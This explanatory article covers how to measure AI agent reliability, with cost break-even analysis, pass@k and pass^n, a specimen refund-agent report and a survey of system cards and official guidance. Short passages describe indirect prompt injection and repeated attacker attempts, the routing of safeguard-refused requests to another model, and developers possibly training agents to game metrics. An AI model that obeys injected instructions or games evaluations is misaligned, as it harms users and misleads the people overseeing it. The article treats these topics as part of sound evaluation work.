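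The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises evaluators to decide on the purpose first, because it affects every later choice. In one example, software screens job applicants. An employer worried about missing suitable candidates should measure what share of them the software selects, while one worried about wasted interviews should measure what share of the selected candidates are suitable.

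### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an undetected error costs a company $200 and a perfect review costs $4. If the agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, errors cost an average of $10 per task without review, so reviewing pays. If it succeeds on 99%, they cost $2, and reviewing costs more than it saves. The break-even failure rate is

$$\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an undetected error}}=\frac{4}{200}=2\%,$$

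so the company should review the work whenever the success rate is below 98%.

This calculation has to use the success rate for the kind of task in question. Suppose the 99% is an average over 10,000 refund requests of two kinds.

| Kind of refund | Requests | Errors | Success rate | Loss per request without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 9,000 | 45 | 99.5% | $1 | No review |
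| Part of an order | 1,000 | 55 | 94.5% | $11 | Review |
| Both | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% | $2 | |

If the company relies on the average and reviews nothing, errors cost it $20,000. Reviewing everything would cost $40,000. Reviewing only the partial refunds would cost $4,000, and errors in the other refunds would cost $9,000, for a total of $13,000. Assuming that partial refunds succeed 99% of the time therefore costs the company an extra $7 per partial refund.

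A small test can lead to the same mistake. An agent that fails three of 300 independent runs has a measured success rate of 99%, but the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. That interval includes the break-even rate of 2%, so the company can't yet tell whether to review. A test would need 149 runs without a failure to support a success rate of at least 98%.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only half, the break-even failure rate doubles to 4%. Review is then still worthwhile at a success rate of 95%, where it saves $5 for every $4 spent, but not at 97%, where it saves only $3.

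The company can save more if the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, and staff review only the 20% of results with the lowest confidence. If the agent's discrimination, the measure of that separation, is 0.90, those results contain about 80% of the errors. Reviews cost $0.80 per task and the remaining errors $2, for a total of $2.80, compared with $4 for reviewing everything. At a discrimination of 0.57, the value for the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests on GAIA, the reviewed results would contain only about 27% of the errors. The total would be about $8.10, so reviewing everything would be cheaper.

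Calibration matters more when the company acts on the agent's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a team whose software blocks any code change in which an agent is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. When the agent reports 90% confidence, it is right only 55% of the time, so the software blocks dozens of legitimate changes.

### Retries, attackers and dangerous abilities

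Pass@k reflects how useful a model is in practice only if the user can recognise a success. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program but also 10% of the wrong ones. If the programmer keeps sampling programs until one passes, 19% of the accepted programs will be wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, 4% of them will be wrong. An evaluator who reports pass@k for such work should therefore also report the tests' error rate.

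Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack also needs to know how well the model can perform at its best, but testing with default settings may not show this. A model can refuse a task it is able to do, or fail because the prompt suits another model better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends capability elicitation, which means improving prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires. Evaluators should record each change and its effect, because they can also tune the set-up so closely to the test that the score overstates what the model can do.

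Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much safeguards can change a score. The two are the same model, but the public version, Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block some requests about biology and computer security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The Mythos 5.1 score is the better measure of what the model can do, but ordinary customers should expect performance closer to the Fable 5.1 score.

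Independent testers faced the same choice with an earlier version, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains. When a safeguard flagged a request sent through Anthropic's API, the model refused it. Testers could count the refusal as a failure or pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the whole service, including refusals and replacement answers. Both approaches are reasonable, but readers can't compare the scores unless each tester reports which system produced them.

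For a model's defences, the relevant figure is how often they withstand all of an attacker's attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. This is pass^n from the defender's side. A rate per attempt can look much more reassuring. In another test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once 19% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so testers have to measure the result over many attempts directly.

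### A specimen report

The following report concerns an invented model, Marlin 3, that a company wants to use for refunds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding emailed refund requests of up to $500 and paying them without review |
| System | Marlin 3, version of November 2, 2026; high reasoning effort; temperature 1; at most 8,000 output tokens per step |
| Scaffold | DeskLoop 1.4 with tools for orders, payments and email; at most 40 tool calls per run |
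| Task sample | 200 requests, drawn at random from 18,400 that customers sent from July to September 2026; none used for tuning |
| Runs | Five per request, one with the original message and four with rewordings; 1,000 in total |
| Grading | Automatic check of the payment and the policy steps; staff rechecked all failures and 100 random successes |
| Pass@1 | 92.4% (95% interval 89% to 95%) |
| Pass^5 | 84.0% (95% interval 79% to 89%) |
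| Requests by number of successful runs | Five: 168. Four: 14. Three: 6. Two: 4. One: 2. None: 6 |
| Failed runs by severity | 49 low (needless handover to staff); 22 medium (wrong amount, under $50); 5 high (money sent to the wrong account) |
| Stated confidence | The 200 runs with the lowest confidence include 34 of the 76 failures |
| Cost | $0.40 and three minutes per run |
| Do not extend to | Refunds above $500, complaints, warranty claims, photographs as evidence, other languages, other scaffolds or versions of the model |

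The second part of the report divides the same 200 requests by kind and then by human time.

| Group | Requests | Pass@1 (95% interval) | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 110 | 98.4% (97% to 100%) | 95% |
| Part of an order | 60 | 89.0% (83% to 95%) | 78% |
| Refund to a different card | 30 | 77.3% (65% to 90%) | 57% |
| Under 10 minutes | 130 | 96.9% (95% to 99%) | 92% |
| 10 to 30 minutes | 55 | 88.4% (82% to 95%) | 76% |
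| Over 30 minutes | 15 | 68.0% (48% to 88%) | 47% |

The intervals treat the five runs of a request as one cluster. With the costs from the earlier example, the company should review partial refunds and refunds to a different card. Whole-order refunds fail 1.6% of the time, which is below the break-even rate of 2%, but the interval extends to about 3%. The company should test more whole-order refunds before it stops reviewing them.

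The severity of the failures could change this decision, and readers can't work it out from the success rate of 92.4% alone. Suppose a needless handover costs $5, a wrong amount $100 and a payment to the wrong account $2,000. The 76 failures then cost $12,445, or about $12 per run, and the five payments to the wrong account make up 80% of the total. If all five happened when a customer asked for a refund to a different card, the company could avoid most of the loss by not letting the agent make such refunds.

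The distribution of successes shows how much the company could gain from retries or from better instructions. The agent failed six requests in all five wordings, so retrying is unlikely to help with those. It had mixed results on 26 others, so it is worth checking whether particular wordings caused the failures.

### What developers and leaderboards publish

System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, now contain some of these items. The summary table in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 mostly gives one average per benchmark, over five runs at the highest reasoning effort, but some of the detailed results include more than an average. One example is FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 engineering and research projects on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1's average score was 0.57 out of 1, and its median score per task was 0.56, compared with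 0.41 for Fable 5. The card also reports that 5% of runs failed outright and 38% scored above 0.8. These additional figures are more useful than the average to someone who has to plan for bad results.

How a benchmark counts success can matter as much as the choice of model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it. A person who finishes the agent's work by hand may benefit from a mostly finished task, but the score without partial credit is the relevant one for unattended work.

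The card's error margins do not all suit the same purpose. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, based on 660 runs for Mythos 5.1 and 990 for each of the other models. An analyst would get these values by treating every run as a separate task. But there are only 66 tasks, so the standard error is probably too small for a claim about other tasks of the same kind.

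Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research, and its scores have a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that on two thirds of these tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. A scientist who reads that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% should therefore find out which kinds of task it solves.

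OpenAI's card gives 95% intervals for some of its safety tests. OpenAI built one set of tests from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it says the error rates don't represent average use. In an update six days after publication, it added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. Later that month, it corrected the model's scores on a medical benchmark because a setting had been wrong. A report therefore needs a date and a list of changes, or readers may keep using a withdrawn number.

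Public leaderboards tend to be briefer. The summary in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points on an intelligence index, the highest of 74 models. It also reports that an average task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes, making the model one of the slowest and most expensive on the list. A buyer can use these numbers to decide which models to try, but the index doesn't show whether a model would solve the same task again.

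The largest audit of published results, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found that most lack basic information about the test. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked each record for the temperature and maximum output length and, for agents, the test plan and its limits. At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

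In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the number of tasks or runs. Some of the missing details may also be in documents that the audit's software didn't read. The audit's data contained none of the basic settings for developers' own results, although system cards such as Anthropic's describe some of them in prose. Even so, a buyer who compares models in a database won't see those settings next to the scores.

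Reuel and colleagues propose a record that links every score to the exact test that produced it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The record has a detailed view for researchers and a plain one for officials and other readers. A researcher might see that the temperature is missing, while an official would read that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. The specimen could similarly put the intended use, the severe failures and the exclusions on top and the settings below.

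### What official guidance asks for

The draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, covers much of the specimen. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for single test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice.

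The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but the Princeton researchers consider repeated runs essential for measuring consistency. They want the final version to ask for reports of the variation between runs of each task, the effect of rewording, and the distribution of failures by severity. They also argue that nobody can judge an agent's safety without transcripts. In their own tests on airline customer service, the transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not reveal.

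The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to test under conditions close to the intended use. For example, a test for a customer-service application should have realistic prompts and conversations. The network also asks for the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts when the goal is to find out what each model can do. Its guidance does not cover most of the special problems of testing agents or how to interpret results, so a company that follows it will have a sound test but must still decide whether a result of 92.4% is good enough.

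NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is about assessing the effects of AI systems in real use, may offer more specific help. It starts from the observation that requirements and test methods differ greatly between applications.

### How much reliability unattended work needs

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends that companies set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real use. The minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy and the damage it could do. For example, a chatbot that handles payments needs higher scores for consistency and safety than an assistant for internal research.

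The Princeton researchers give no minimums for ordinary business uses. They apply the 99.9% to 99.999% range mentioned earlier to unattended work that could endanger critical infrastructure or public safety, and in March 2026 they judged that no agent came close. Models can reach such figures on single, narrow tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, but an agent running a power plant would have to meet many other requirements.

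The break-even formula gives a rough idea of what these percentages mean. If a review costs $4, a success rate of 99.9% is high enough to skip the review when an error costs up to $4,000, and 99.999% is high enough when an error costs up to $400,000. The formula only applies to damage that money can compensate for, so it can't justify accepting a rare chance of someone's death.

Such high rates are also expensive to demonstrate. By the rule of three, supporting a 99.999% success rate takes about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. Those runs would cost about $8 million at the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis paid for Claude Fable 5.2. For the most dangerous work, a company therefore can't rely on testing alone and also has to limit what the agent can do and make its actions reversible. The Princeton researchers consider reversibility especially important when no person checks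 an action first.

The researchers also recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals, because providers update their models often and a newer version isn't always more reliable. When a model fails, the company should record the cause, such as inconsistency or misplaced confidence. The researchers base this proposal on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous reports of incidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. Companies also have a legal reason to care about reliability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

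Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that minimum scores also carry risks. Developers might train agents to do well on the metrics without removing the causes of failure, and managers might treat a passing score as enough reason to deploy an agent. The researchers consider passing scores necessary for deployment but not sufficient. They advise companies to keep human oversight and monitoring, and to build tests from their own data.

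### The case for one headline number

A report like the specimen takes longer to read than a single score. It also costs more to produce, because a rough average needs only one run per task. Someone choosing among 74 models can't study 74 such reports, especially if each developer has tested a different set of tasks. Single scores from an independent tester let them rank all the models.

The best argument for a single score is that it gives developers fewer results to choose from. Suppose two agents are equally reliable, and each of Princeton's twelve metrics is equally likely to favour either one. If the metrics were independent, there would be a 99.95% chance that each agent led on at least one, and both developers could then advertise a win. The metrics are related, which lowers that chance, but developers would still be tempted to advertise only the metrics that favour them. A score on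 questions that developers have never seen is harder to manipulate, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new US programme that tests models this way.

A single score still depends on someone's choice of tasks, weights and settings. Fable 5.1 got its highest score on FrontierCode 1.1, a benchmark of software changes, at medium reasoning effort. At higher settings it made more unrequested changes, which the benchmark counts as failures. Anthropic therefore reports the medium-effort result, 63.6%, although most of its other results are for the highest setting. It explains this, but a reader who saw only the summary score wouldn't know that the settings differed.

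Selective reporting is easier to prevent if evaluators name the tasks, settings, metrics and minimum scores before the test and then publish all the results. The headline score can stay at the top of the report for readers who want to draw up a shortlist. Rabanser and colleagues likewise want developers to report reliability in addition to accuracy.

The extra work is also often small. Severity ratings and tests on a company's own requests take more effort, but developers who average five runs per task already have the data for pass^5 and could publish it next to the average without running more tests.
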